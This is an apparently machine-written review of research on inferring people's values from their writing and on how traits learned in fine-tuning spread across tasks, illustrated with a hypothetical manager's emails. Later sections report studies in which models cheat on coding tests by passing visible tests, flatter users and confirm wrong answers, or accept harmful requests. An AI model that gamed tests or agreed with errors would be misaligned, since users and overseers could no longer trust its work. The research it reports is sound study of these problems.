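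Correctly identifying the value a sentence expresses does not necessarily reveal what its writer values. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, tested value detection on sentences from news articles and political manifestos. A journalist who reports a party's promise to secure the border writes a sentence that expresses the value of security, but she may care little about security herself.

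### What people write about

If people write more about what matters to them, their choice of subjects should reveal their values. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) tested this idea under favourable conditions. They asked 767 people to write for six minutes about their most important values and for another six about what they had done in the past week. The participants also completed Schwartz's questionnaire. The researchers then identified groups of words that tended to occur together, such as words about faith, honesty or work, and counted how often each person used them.

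Even when participants were writing about their values, the themes in their writing were only weakly linked to their questionnaire scores. People who wrote about religion scored higher on tradition, for instance. But where a theme was linked to a value, it usually accounted for only about 1–4% of the variation in people's scores. The links were weaker still in the status updates of 1,260 Facebook users who had taken the same questionnaire.

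Boyd and colleagues think the questionnaire is partly to blame. The themes in the essays about values were related to 14 of the 27 themes in the essays about the past week, whereas the questionnaire scores were related to only six. If they are right, the weak correlations understate what can be learned from text. But their comparison favours text, because someone who mentions God in one essay is likely to mention church in the other. The 16 value themes also had more chances to match something than the ten questionnaire scores did.

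In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues (2020) used a list of 1,068 words chosen to fit Schwartz's theory, each assigned to one value. Both "safe" and "dangerous" count towards security, because people who care about security should use both more often. The researchers applied the dictionary to the essays that Boyd and colleagues had collected and to the status updates of 1,339 Facebook users.

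| | Essays | Facebook updates |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount of text per person | About 200 words | More than 3,000 words |
| Values for which dictionary and questionnaire scores were significantly correlated | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Size of those correlations | 0.12 to 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| Average match between a person's two value profiles | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| The same match after removing what people have in common | 0.20 | 0.10 |

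The essays gave better results than the Facebook updates even though they contained far less text, presumably because the participants had been asked about their values. Dana's refusals, which total about forty words, are more like the updates, since nobody asked her what matters to her.

The last two rows of the table differ because most people rank values in a similar order. A learner that guessed the average order for everybody would do fairly well without reading anything. The values Booth found in all of Fielding's novels raised the same problem. Only the last row measures how much the text reveals about a person's differences from others. For comparison, when people who knew someone well described that person's values, the match was 0.66 after the same correction.

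Results for individual Facebook users also varied widely around the average of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.38. If they were roughly normally distributed, the distinctive part of the dictionary's profile would be negatively related to the questionnaire's for about four users in ten. The learner would have described those people better by assuming they were average.

Some words were more closely linked to a different value than the one they referred to. People who used more benevolence words in their essays scored slightly higher on benevolence, but the link with conformity was stronger. Words about power and security were most closely related to self-direction, and had no significant link with the values they were meant to measure. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that people consider it admirable to express kindness and embarrassing to express a desire for power. If a manager often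 expresses concern for her team in emails, this may therefore mainly show that she knows what managers are expected to write.

In surveys, Republican voters in the United States tend to value openness to change less than Democrats do. But when Ponizovskiy and colleagues analysed American party manifestos from 1960 to 2016, they found more words related to openness in the Republican ones. They suggest that words such as "freedom" and "liberty" can defend existing arrangements, for example on gun ownership. A reader could correctly recognise freedom as the value expressed and still misjudge what the writers want to preserve.

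### What a small correlation means for one person

A correlation can be statistically significant and still be of little use for judging an individual. Suppose that scores from text and scores on a value both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of r between them. If a person's text score is above average, the probability that the value is also more important to them than to the average person is

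P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A coin toss would be right half the time.

| Correlation | Shared variation | Chance that the guess is right | Odds, starting from even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 53% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.16 | 3% | 55% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.31 | 10% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.70, for comparison | 49% | 75% | 3 to 1 |

In the hopeful version of the odds calculation, a single email from Dana doubled the odds. In the Facebook study, thousands of words by one person changed the odds from 1 to 1 to only about 1.2 to 1, and that was for the value with the strongest correlation. This change already reflects all of the person's status updates, so a learner can't apply it again for each one.

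A more extreme score is better evidence. With a correlation of 0.16, someone whose text score was higher than about 98% of others' would have a 63% chance of being above average on the value. Small correlations are also useful for comparing large groups, because individual errors tend to cancel out. A researcher could use the dictionary to find out whether one region's bloggers care more about tradition than another's. An assistant answering one manager's email can't average out its errors about her this way.

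Learners can also combine many clues. Ponizovskiy and colleagues describe a study in which Chen and colleagues analysed the 1,000 most recent Reddit contributions of each of 799 people. No single category of words had a correlation above 0.18 with any value, but all the categories together accounted for 14–18% of the variation. That is equivalent to a correlation of around 0.4, which would make the guess in the table right about 63% of the time. But fitting dozens of categories to a few hundred people can exaggerate such results, and much larger samples have given a lower figure for personality.

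### Personality and small words

Research on personality traits, which are distinct from values, comes closer to studying style because it includes function words such as pronouns and articles, which Boyd and colleagues left out. Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2022), in *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment*, combined 31 samples with a total of 85,724 people. The studies measured five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) and used a program that counts words in fixed categories. The average amount of text per person ranged from about 40 words in one sample to about 115,000 in another.

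For each trait, the strongest correlation between a word category and people's self-descriptions was between 0.08 and 0.14. All 52 categories together explained 5.1% of the variation on average. According to the supplementary tables, people who used "I" more often were slightly less emotionally stable (−0.10), and those who used more articles were slightly more open (0.09). Correlations with content words were similarly small. The largest was for anger words, which less agreeable people used more (−0.14).

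The tables also cover length, the most noticeable feature of Dana's emails. Word count had a correlation of 0.00 with conscientiousness and 0.02 with agreeableness. Writing a short essay or posting little online is different from sending a brief refusal, so Dana's brevity may still be informative. But these correlations give a learner reason not to assume that people who write little are efficient or cold.

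The same 52 word categories explained 38.5% of the variation in observers' ratings of the writers or speakers, over seven times as much as in people's descriptions of themselves. The observers' ratings came from only five studies, and observers may sometimes notice things that people miss about themselves. But the word category correlated with both kinds of rating in only 20 of the 260 combinations of a category and a trait. So many of the words that influence a reader's impression seem to have little to do with how writers see themselves.

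This could cause errors in a language model, which is trained on what people write about each other as well as what they write about themselves. If most readers would find Dana's emails cold, a model might predict their reaction very well and wrongly present it as a fact about Dana. Asking more readers or more models would not reveal the error if they all responded the same way.

### What language models infer about real people

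Language models should be better at inferring values than programs that count words, because they can take account of context, but some of the evidence comes from simulated people. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *EAVIT*, took 20 people's answers to ten questions about values in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. They had GPT-4 use the answers to play each person, much as other researchers build "digital twins", and give opinions on 20 social topics. Their system then inferred the values from those opinions with 78% accuracy.

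None of the 20 people wrote any of this text, so the test is circular in the same way as the PROSE test. Zhu and colleagues hope that analysing people's ordinary online writing will reveal what they conceal in questionnaires, such as selfishness. The results for power words in real people's text suggest that people conceal such things in public writing too.

*AI and My Values* (2026) reports a study in which people chatted casually with a language model, which then estimated how important 19 values from a newer version of Schwartz's theory were to each of them. Participants compared a chart of these estimates with one based on their own questionnaire answers, without knowing which was which. Three quarters thought the questionnaire chart represented them better, and the other quarter preferred the model's. That is a respectable result for casual conversation, but it doesn't show how much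 the model had learned about each person, since a chart of the average person's values might also have won some of the comparisons.

For eight of the 19 values, the model's ratings were more internally consistent than the participants' own. This doesn't show that the ratings were accurate, because a model that applied a stereotype to everybody would also be consistent. The model interpreted one man's silence on a topic as a sign that he didn't value it, but he said he just didn't think about it. The model's explanation was so fluent that he began to doubt his own view. A model could make the same mistake about Dana, whose refusals don't mention friendship, fairness or her family.

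*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such errors. It introduces MyScholarQA, a research assistant that reads papers a researcher has chosen and infers what the researcher knows, how they do research, how they write, whom they write for and what positions they hold. The assistant then uses this profile to suggest ways of tailoring its reports.

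The system seemed excellent in tests with simulated users, where an AI judge found that 97% of the statements in its profiles were consistent with the papers they cited. Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each. The researchers brought five papers and judged the system's profiles, suggestions and reports. They were satisfied with 73% of these outputs, and some were surprised by how much the profiles contained. The most common mistakes in the profile statements they rejected would also be easy to make with Dana's emails.

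| Fault | Share of rejected profile statements | What it might look like for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Terms or details that don't fit the person's field | 28% | Calling her an accountant because she mentions a budget |
| Applying something from a few papers to the person in general | 18% | Concluding from four refusals that she is blunt with everyone |
| Treating a convention of the field as a personal trait | 13% | Attributing the company's usual way of declining meetings to her |
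| A false contrast, such as "you are X, not Y" | 12% | "You value efficiency, not harmony" when she values both |

The earlier test missed these faults because the statements could be consistent with the papers and still be wrong about the person. Balepur and colleagues also checked whether AI judges could predict the participants' reactions. Four models saw the same material as the participants, plus six examples and a definition of the fault to look for. Each output that a participant disliked was accompanied by two that the same person liked, so always answering "liked" would have been right two thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that.

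Better prompts or newer models might improve on this result, but it still casts doubt on evaluations that use AI judges to decide whether a description fits a person, including PROSE's. Participants' satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, because people can accept a flattering description that is wrong or reject an accurate one. The study provides only limited evidence about inferring traits from a person's own writing, since participants could bring papers they merely admired. A profile based on such papers may describe what a researcher aspires to, but it can't show that their own prose reveals those aspirations.

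### Style with the topic held fixed

None of these studies shows whether style reveals values when the content is the same. Boyd and colleagues removed function words, and Ponizovskiy and colleagues counted words that refer to values. Koutsoumpis and colleagues combined studies that included function words, but the participants could write about different things. People who describe their own problems use "I" more than people who discuss politics, so even pronoun use can reflect the subject. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence that Dana's flat wording reveals a value, and the correlations for content can't replace that evidence.

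To test whether writing style reveals values, researchers could ask many people to decline the same meeting, for the same reason, in an email to the same colleague. They would measure the participants' values separately, preferably through their choices as well as a questionnaire, and then test how well a model predicts those values from the emails. To check that the model was using style, they could also test it on versions of the emails rewritten in neutral wording. If its predictions were just as good for the rewritten emails, it must have been relying on remaining differences in content.

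Such a study would need about 780 writers for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10 at the usual level of significance, or about 190 for a correlation of 0.20. The human tests of DITTO and PROSE had 16 participants each, which would have been far too few to detect correlations of this size even if the tests had measured values.

### The person or the group

One experiment shows that language models draw conclusions about people from style alone. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in standard American English, and asked what the speakers were like. The models associated the African American English texts with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, they were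 also more likely to convict those speakers and sentence them to death.

The same models described African Americans much more favourably when the researchers asked about them directly. Training on human ratings had made the models' explicit statements more positive but hadn't removed the prejudice about dialect. The experiment used models up to GPT-4, and newer ones may behave differently. But it shows that a developer can't find out how a model interprets someone's style by asking it about that person's group.

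Hofmann and colleagues were measuring prejudice, so they didn't compare the models' conclusions with the speakers' actual traits. Millions of people share a dialect, so a reader can't infer from it which of them are hardworking or kind. The models responded to how something was said by applying a stereotype about people who speak that way. The persona selection model would predict an error of this kind.

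Balepur and colleagues found a milder case when checking profiles of simulated users. The system had flagged "slightly awkward phrasing" in some papers as a sign that the researcher might not be a native English speaker. That may have been a reasonable guess, but it gave no information about what the researcher valued. If Dana writes in her second language, a model might likewise attribute her short, plain sentences to the directness that people associate with her nationality, when she simply finds long sentences difficult.

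A learner can also seem to understand individuals when it is only making inferences about groups. Ponizovskiy and colleagues found that older people referred to tradition more often in their writing, and surveys show that older people tend to value it more. Suppose that age has a correlation of 0.4 with how often people mention tradition and 0.3 with how much they value it. Those two links alone would produce a correlation of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 between mentioning tradition and valuing it. That is about as strong as the correlations in the Facebook updates, and it could arise even if the text revealed nothing about a person's values beyond what their age predicts.

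Models have some knowledge of how values differ between groups. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. When asked how somebody from a particular country would answer, all four models moved closer to the real answers from that country. GPT-5.4's average distance from the real answers fell from 0.34 to 0.27, where 0 is a perfect match. The improvement was greatest on conspicuous subjects such as religion and gender roles, and the models had more difficulty with trust in institutions and democracy.

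The language of the question was a much less useful clue. When the researchers translated the questions without naming a country, the models' answers changed, but the answers of three of the four models moved slightly further from those of people who speak the language. A feature of the text can therefore change a model's answers about values without making them more accurate.

Even perfect knowledge of group averages would not be enough to predict every individual's answers. If 62% of people in a country choose a certain answer, a model that predicts it for everyone will be wrong about the other 38%. This can be a sensible starting point when no other information is available, but the errors fall on the people who differ from their group, for whom a personal model would be most useful.

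To test whether a model had inferred values particular to Dana, researchers could pair her with another manager of the same age, gender, nationality and rank. The model would describe each manager's values from her emails, and each manager would say which description was hers. If the model had inferred only what such managers tend to value, they would choose correctly about half the time.

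## Whether preferences learned from one kind of writing hold in other tasks

Suppose a colleague's father dies, and Dana asks the model that writes her refusals to write a letter of condolence. Whether the letter suits her depends on what she wants from such a letter and on how training on refusals has changed the way the model writes one. Researchers use "transfer" both for a person's preferences carrying over to a new task and for the effects of a model's training carrying over. The model may write the letter in the flat style of her refusals even if she never would.

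| | Dana wants a short, flat letter | Dana wants a longer, warmer letter |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a short, flat letter | The letter suits her | The model has extended a preference to a task where she doesn't have it |
| The model writes a longer, warmer letter | The model has missed a preference she does have | The letter suits her, though the model may just have used its default style |

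A researcher can tell which row applies by reading the model's letters, but needs Dana's own letters or her choices between drafts to tell which column applies.

Shaikh and colleagues think the preferences a person demonstrates are often specific to one domain. They point out that the email a person prefers depends on the task and the audience, such as a friend or a stranger, as well as on personal style. Bell's research on audience design supports this.

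A value can still hold across tasks that call for different styles. If Dana keeps refusals short out of consideration for busy colleagues, the same consideration should lead her to write more to a grieving one. If she is brief just out of habit, her condolence letter might be as short as her refusals. So correctly predicting her style in a new task doesn't show that a learner has identified a value.

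### The same people on another subject

The most direct evidence about people comes from interviews on public policy. For *HugAgent* (2025), Li, Mo and colleagues recruited participants online and kept 54 who passed quality checks. A chatbot interviewed them about universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and denser housing. Participants also answered a questionnaire about how their views would change in hypothetical circumstances, such as camera operators keeping footage for only two days.

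Language models then had to predict whether a participant would say that a factor such as crime increases or decreases support for a policy. They also had to predict the participant's answers to the hypothetical questions, and a prediction counted as correct if it was close enough to the actual answer on a rating scale. Li and colleagues varied the information they gave GPT-4o about the participant.

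| Basis for the prediction | Effect of a factor | Views in hypothetical circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| The person's interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The person's interview on a different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| The person's demographic background only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Somebody else's interview on the same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
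| The person's own answers two weeks earlier | 84.8% | 85.7% |

On the questions about factors, an interview on the same topic improved GPT-4o's accuracy by 16 percentage points, but an interview with the same person on a different topic improved it by less than a tenth of a point. On the hypothetical questions, an interview on a different topic helped about a fifth as much as one on the same topic. On both kinds of question, GPT-4o would have been more accurate if it had ignored the interview on the different topic and always given the most common answer. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, an interview on a different topic helped about 18% as much as one on the same topic on the questions about factors, and 4% as much on the hypothetical ones. Newer models might learn more from an interview on a different topic, although GPT-5.1 was no better than GPT-4o at the questions about factors when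 given an interview on the same topic.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models match each question to what the person said about that topic, instead of reasoning from a consistent picture of the person. But their results could also arise if people's views on healthcare reveal little about their views on cameras. The human figures in the table don't rule this out. They come from 13 participants who answered the same questions again after two weeks, so they show that people's views on a topic are fairly stable, but not that their views on different topics are connected. Asking human readers to predict a participant's answers about cameras from that person's healthcare interview would help test whether they are.

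Li and colleagues nevertheless expect that preferences learned on one topic can transfer to another, because people express stable values whatever they are discussing. As evidence, they report that for four participants, GPT-4o's accuracy with an interview on a different topic was always between its accuracy with an interview on the same topic and its accuracy with no interview. The results for the questions about factors were as follows:

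| Participant | Same topic | Different topic | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 31% |
| 3 | 67% | 67% | 47% |
| 4 | 57% | 51% | 31% |

The order is less strict than Li and colleagues suggest. For two participants, an interview on a different topic was exactly as useful as one on the same topic. For the fourth participant's hypothetical questions, an interview on a different topic was no more useful than background information. On average, though, a score combining both kinds of question follows the reported order.

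These four people were also unusual. Given only their backgrounds, GPT-4o averaged 36% accuracy on their questions about factors, compared with 58% for all participants. Random guessing would have averaged 50% because each question had two possible answers, so these people's views were often the opposite of what the model predicted from their backgrounds. An interview on almost any subject could correct such a mistaken stereotype. It would help much less with people whose views were typical of their background, which may be why the benefit nearly vanished in the full group.

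One participant's interviews give the best example of values carrying over. This person opposed cheap apartments because they might bring crime, and supported cameras because they might prevent it. They also objected to redistribution in both healthcare and housing, and wanted less government except in policing. A reader who noticed the concern with safety in the housing interview could have predicted the support for cameras. But the participant stated these principles outright, so the reader would have needed only the content of the answers. Dana's refusals don't contain a comparable statement of principle. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the way people phrased their answers was informative.

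### Similar strangers and new samples

A written summary of someone's preferences might carry over to other tasks better than raw interviews. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write such summaries from records of people's choices. A second model then used the summary to predict which of two items the person would choose. One dataset recorded which replies people preferred in dialogue, and another which news articles they clicked on.

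Summaries based on dialogue predicted choices of news articles 74.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for summaries by the same model before its special training. Summaries based on news clicks predicted preferences in dialogue 51.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing with 1,000 test cases.

The test behind the 74.9% figure measured whether people with similar histories make similar choices. It could not directly test whether one person's preferences carry over from one setting to another, because the dialogue and the news clicks came from different people. Liu and colleagues compared the histories in the two datasets, selected the 1,000 most similar pairs of users, and used a summary of one user's history to predict the other's choice. They acknowledge that the available data only allowed them to simulate transfer.

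Shared interests are the most likely explanation. If one person often discusses football and another often clicks on football news, a summary of the first person that mentions football will help predict the second person's clicks. Liu and colleagues partly attribute the result to the topics that the two datasets share. In their ordinary news test, predictions based on summaries of users' own clicks were right 71.4% of the time. The test cases differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a summary of a stranger seems to have worked about as well as a summary of the user. Such a summary could predict that Dana will read an article about budgets without capturing anything particular to her.

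Another approach is to give the model a few samples from the new subject. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*, use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They first train on many combinations of users and subjects to find a starting point from which those weights can adapt quickly. For a new subject with K samples, the training then minimises roughly this quantity:

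error on the samples + (1/K) × (1 + αH) × distance from the starting point

H measures how uncertain the model is about the samples, from 0 to 1, and α controls how much that uncertainty matters. The distance gives more weight to changes that strongly affect the model's predictions. At the same level of uncertainty, the penalty is five times as strong with one sample as with five. If Dana supplied a single condolence letter, the model would therefore stay close to what it had learned from other people and subjects, and would move further from it as she supplied more.

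Wang and colleagues tested whether learned preferences hold in conversations with an AI assistant about politics, music, finance, beauty and food, subjects their training had not covered. An automatic evaluator compared each answer with a reference answer. The method won 79.4% of comparisons on familiar subjects. On the new subjects, it won 73.2% with five samples and 59.5% with none. In a separate comparison, a single sample raised the win rate from 54.7% to 66.9%.

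Samples from the new subject made a large difference even though the model already had a summary of the user's earlier conversations. This fits the view that preferences are often specific to a subject. But the model may have improved partly by learning what makes a good answer about finance for any user. A comparison with samples from a different user would have separated the two effects. The evaluation also relied on an automatic judge, so no user confirmed that an answer was what they wanted.

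Wang and colleagues give an example about interests, not style. When a user asked how to relax after a busy day, their model drew on the user's earlier conversations to suggest a walk through a historic neighbourhood, some reading about history and a bubble tea. Knowing Dana's favourite drink would help a model answer the same question for her, but it wouldn't help with a letter of condolence.

### Which corrections to keep

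*Learning What to Keep* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the corrections people make to drafts, which are closer to style. Dana might tell her model, "Leave out the apology, and mention that the budget closes on Thursday." Leaving out the apology could apply to many emails, but the budget deadline applies only to this one. A model would mention the budget in every refusal if it kept both corrections, and would have to learn about apologies again if it discarded both.

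Their method, SkillGrain, splits feedback into separate rules and keeps those it predicts will be useful again. Part of the training reward is 2^(−n), where n is the number of one-off details the model wrongly keeps, so each one halves that part of the reward. The training tasks were essays on set topics, emails and Yelp reviews. The researchers also tested the method on two tasks it hadn't been trained on, product reviews and abstracts. Averaged over all five tasks, SkillGrain beat the best alternative by 1.1 to 1.6 points on three small models. Telling a model without this training to sort feedback in the same way didn't reliably produce better results than using no rules.

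The researchers selected five pieces of each user's past writing, but a language model wrote the new requests and the feedback. The researchers used a fixed procedure to determine beforehand which corrections were lasting preferences, based on what recurred in the past writing. A habit the user no longer cared about would therefore have counted as a preference, and the simulated user would have asked the model to preserve it.

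The two unfamiliar tasks also appear to test the model's general ability to sort feedback, since the method learns each user's rules from that user's own corrections. A useful extension would be to apply the rules learned from a person's feedback on emails to the same person's product reviews, and ask the person which ones still hold. When writing to a customer about a late delivery, Dana might keep "give one reason" but reject "leave out the apology".

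### How far a trained trait spreads

The evidence about what models carry over is better, because researchers can train a model on one subject and count how often it shows the same behaviour on others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) did this with five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They trained each model either to give unsafe advice or to flatter users excessively. For example, after training a model on unsafe answers to medical questions, they measured how often it gave unsafe answers to new medical questions and to questions about do-it-yourself repairs, which the training had not covered. They repeated this with different amounts of data, training times and other settings.

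They found that a model's rate on the trained subject predicts its rate on the other subject. The relationship is close to a straight line after a probit transform, which turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If p_in is the rate on the trained subject, p_out the rate on the other subject and Φ⁻¹ the probit transform, the line is

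Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The slope β measures how strongly behaviour on the other subject follows behaviour on the trained subject. The intercept α determines the rate on the other subject when the rate on the trained subject is 50%.

A model processes text through a series of layers, and the slope depended on which layers the researchers trained. For medical advice and repairs, it was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose, for illustration, that α is −0.8 in both cases and that the model gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions. The probit of 90% is 1.28, so with the steeper slope, the result for repairs is −0.8 + 0.63 × 1.28, or about 0.01, which corresponds to an unsafe-answer rate of about 50%.

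| Unsafe answers on medicine | Unsafe answers on repairs, first layers trained | Unsafe answers on repairs, last layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 90% | 50% | 37% |
| 98% | 69% | 48% |

In this example, training the last layers reduces the spread only once the model gives unsafe answers to more than half of the medical questions. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that the advantage appears when the model has learned the trait well. Across all ten pairs of subjects they tested for unsafe advice, the slope was lower for the last layers than for the first. In some cases, training only the first layers made the trait spread more than training the whole model did.

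Most other training choices hardly changed the slope. A lower learning rate or shorter training mainly moved a model along the same line, so the trait spread less only because the model had learned it less well. Either change would therefore be a poor solution for a developer who wants Dana's style in refusals but not in condolence letters, because it would weaken her style in both.

The line predicted results well, though not perfectly, for models left out when fitting it, typically explaining 94% of the variation in flattery and 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. The slope from advice on extreme sports to medical advice was only 0.16 for OLMo-3, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

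Flattery spread almost completely from one subject to another. A model that flattered users in 80% of its answers about law did so in roughly 80% of its answers about finance, and it made little difference which layers the researchers had trained. Flattery is partly a matter of tone, so it is arguably closer to Dana's style than dangerous medical advice is. However, legal and financial answers are both advice, and are much more alike than a refusal and a letter of condolence.

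If Dana's habit of not apologizing spread to other tasks as completely as flattery, the errors could be large. Suppose she leaves out the apology in 95% of her refusals but in only 30% of the emails reporting her own mistakes. A model trained only on her refusals would leave it out of about 95% of both. A researcher who measured only the model's consistency would conclude that it had learned a stable trait of hers.

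### The instructions in force during training

Developers often begin a conversation with a standing instruction, such as "You are a helpful assistant", called a system prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that the system prompt used in training affects how far a trait spreads. In their account, a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. If the training prompt elicits something close to the default persona, training changes that default and the trait spreads to other prompts, whereas training under a more unusual prompt mainly changes the local persona, so the trait stays where the model learned it.

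To test this, the researchers fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and fifteen system prompts. Each model learned to mention goblins, reason more briefly, praise users, or cheat on programming tasks by passing the visible tests without solving the problem. Before training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. After training, they measured how far the behaviour was confined to the training prompt by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under that prompt.

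Behaviours learned under prompts further from the default spread less widely to other prompts. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance from the default accounts for roughly half of the variation in the first model and a third in the second. Mentioning goblins is the closest of the four behaviours to a verbal habit. When Llama learned to do this under "You are a helpful assistant", it also did so under many other prompts. The researchers chose this behaviour because of an episode at OpenAI, where a chatbot rewarded for metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona began to mention goblins in unsuitable conversations.

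Zhao and colleagues also tried to change the spread directly. They trained a model to respond to a playful system prompt as it would by default, then taught it each behaviour under that prompt. The difference between the training prompt and the others fell from 62 to 51 percentage points for goblins and from 18.5 to about 0 for cheating. A smaller difference can also mean that the model learned the behaviour less well, so it is evidence of broader spread only if the behaviour remained common. Training the model to treat the playful prompt like another unusual persona also reduced the difference in most cases, though by less, so closeness to the default matters but doesn't seem to be the only influence.

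### When a friendlier manner changes the answer

Zhao and colleagues' experiment on praise shows how training a model to be friendly can affect more than its tone. They trained the model on examples in which a user proposed a solution to a maths problem and the model praised the user before solving the problem. The user's solution was always correct. They then gave the trained model incorrect solutions and measured how often it confirmed them.

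After training under the playful prompt, the model confirmed incorrect solutions 26 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others, though the prompt itself may account for some of the difference. When the researchers first brought the playful persona close to the default one, the difference was only 5.6 points, which suggests that the tendency to agree had spread to other prompts.

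The users in the training examples never made a mistake, so no example rewarded agreeing with one. But the examples fit two rules equally well, encouraging the user and approving whatever the user proposes, and these rules lead to different responses only when the user proposes an incorrect solution. The persona selection model would also predict some of this agreement with mistakes, if people who praise everything tend to agree with everything.

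Dana would face the same risk if she asked for a warmer assistant. She might supply a few friendly emails in which she thanks colleagues for their suggestions and accepts them because they were good. A model that learned to accept suggestions along with the friendly wording could agree to a meeting she wanted to decline or confirm an incorrect budget figure. To prevent this, she could include a friendly email in which she turns down a suggestion or corrects a mistake, to show that her warmth doesn't depend on agreement.

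### What a model of Dana might carry over

The experiments on unsafe advice, flattery and goblins each gave models many examples of one trait that the researchers had chosen. There are only four of Dana's emails, and they contain a mixture of features. DITTO also trains a model by comparing her emails with the model's own drafts, whereas these experiments trained models directly on examples of the trait. Nobody has measured a slope for one person's style after training on a handful of samples. Her sign-off might appear in everything the model writes while her habit of giving a reason appears only in refusals, or the reverse.

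The experiments suggest that a developer could limit the spread by training the model under a system prompt that describes the occasion, such as "Write as Dana declining a routine meeting", and using a different prompt for condolence letters. According to the persona hierarchy model, this should work better the further the prompt moves the model from its default persona, and a dry instruction about meetings may not move it very far.

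Zhao and colleagues offer a further safeguard, persona-preserving regularisation, which penalises changes to the model's responses under a reference persona during training. In one experiment, they rewarded models for solving tasks successfully. Models trained without the penalty cheated in 42–55% of cases, while those trained with it cheated in at most 0.2% under every prompt tested and kept their gains in accuracy. A similar penalty might protect the model's usual way of writing condolence letters while it learned Dana's refusals. It could also stop the model from carrying over a preference that Dana wants applied to both, so somebody would still have to ask her which ones she does.

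Instructions given after training may be less reliable. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. A system prompt telling it to refuse reduced the rate to 26%, but the model had accepted none before this training. So if training has made Dana's model curt in general, telling it to be warm in a particular letter may undo only part of the effect.

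If a task really differs from Dana's refusals, a sample of that task would probably help more than any of these methods. Wang, Han and colleagues' results suggest that even one example from a new subject can be valuable. If Dana has written a condolence letter before, it would also show whether she writes more warmly there than in her refusals.

Researchers could measure both kinds of transfer in one study. They would ask each participant for several refusals and several letters of another kind, then train a model on that participant's refusals alone. The model would write letters of the other kind, and the participant would compare them with letters from the untrained model and from a model trained on someone else's refusals, without knowing which model wrote which.

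| What participants prefer on average | The likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model trained on their own refusals | Something personal carried over, and they wanted it to |
| Either trained model over the untrained one | Training on refusals improved the letters in a way that was not personal |
| The untrained model over both trained ones | The style of the refusals spread to letters where participants didn't want it |

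Participants' own letters would provide a second check. If the model's style changed much less between the two tasks than the participant's did, the model would have carried over habits of style that the participant did not.

To learn about values, the study would also need a task in which the same value calls for a different style. For Dana, a good choice would be handover notes for a new colleague. If she writes short refusals to save her colleagues time, she should write detailed notes, because two lines would leave the newcomer with a day of questions. If she is protecting her own time, she might well write only two lines. Dana and a model trained on her refusals should each choose between a short and a detailed draft of the notes, and Dana should choose without seeing the model's answer.

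## Whether people want text that resembles their own

People often want something done for them differently from the way they do it themselves. Someone who writes two-line handover notes, for example, might still choose a detailed draft over a short one when a model offers both. If so, a model that copied their writing perfectly would produce the wrong text.

DITTO's user study doesn't rule this out. Participants liked drafts from a model trained on their demonstrations, but they had written those demonstrations to show the model what they wanted. The emails in Dana's outbox show what she did on ordinary days, which she may not endorse. To find out whether people want a copy of their ordinary behaviour, researchers would have to record it and offer people a copy alongside alternatives, without saying which is which.

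### Riding in a car that copies its passenger

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) ran this test on driving. They had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator as they would on a real road. In a later session, the students rode in simulated self-driving cars. One car repeated the student's own driving, one drove aggressively, one defensively, and one copied another student. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out telltale jerks so that students wouldn't recognise their own driving. The students then rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own.

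The researchers scored each driving style for defensiveness by averaging measures such as distance to the car in front and speed in turns. Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own in at least one of four traffic situations.

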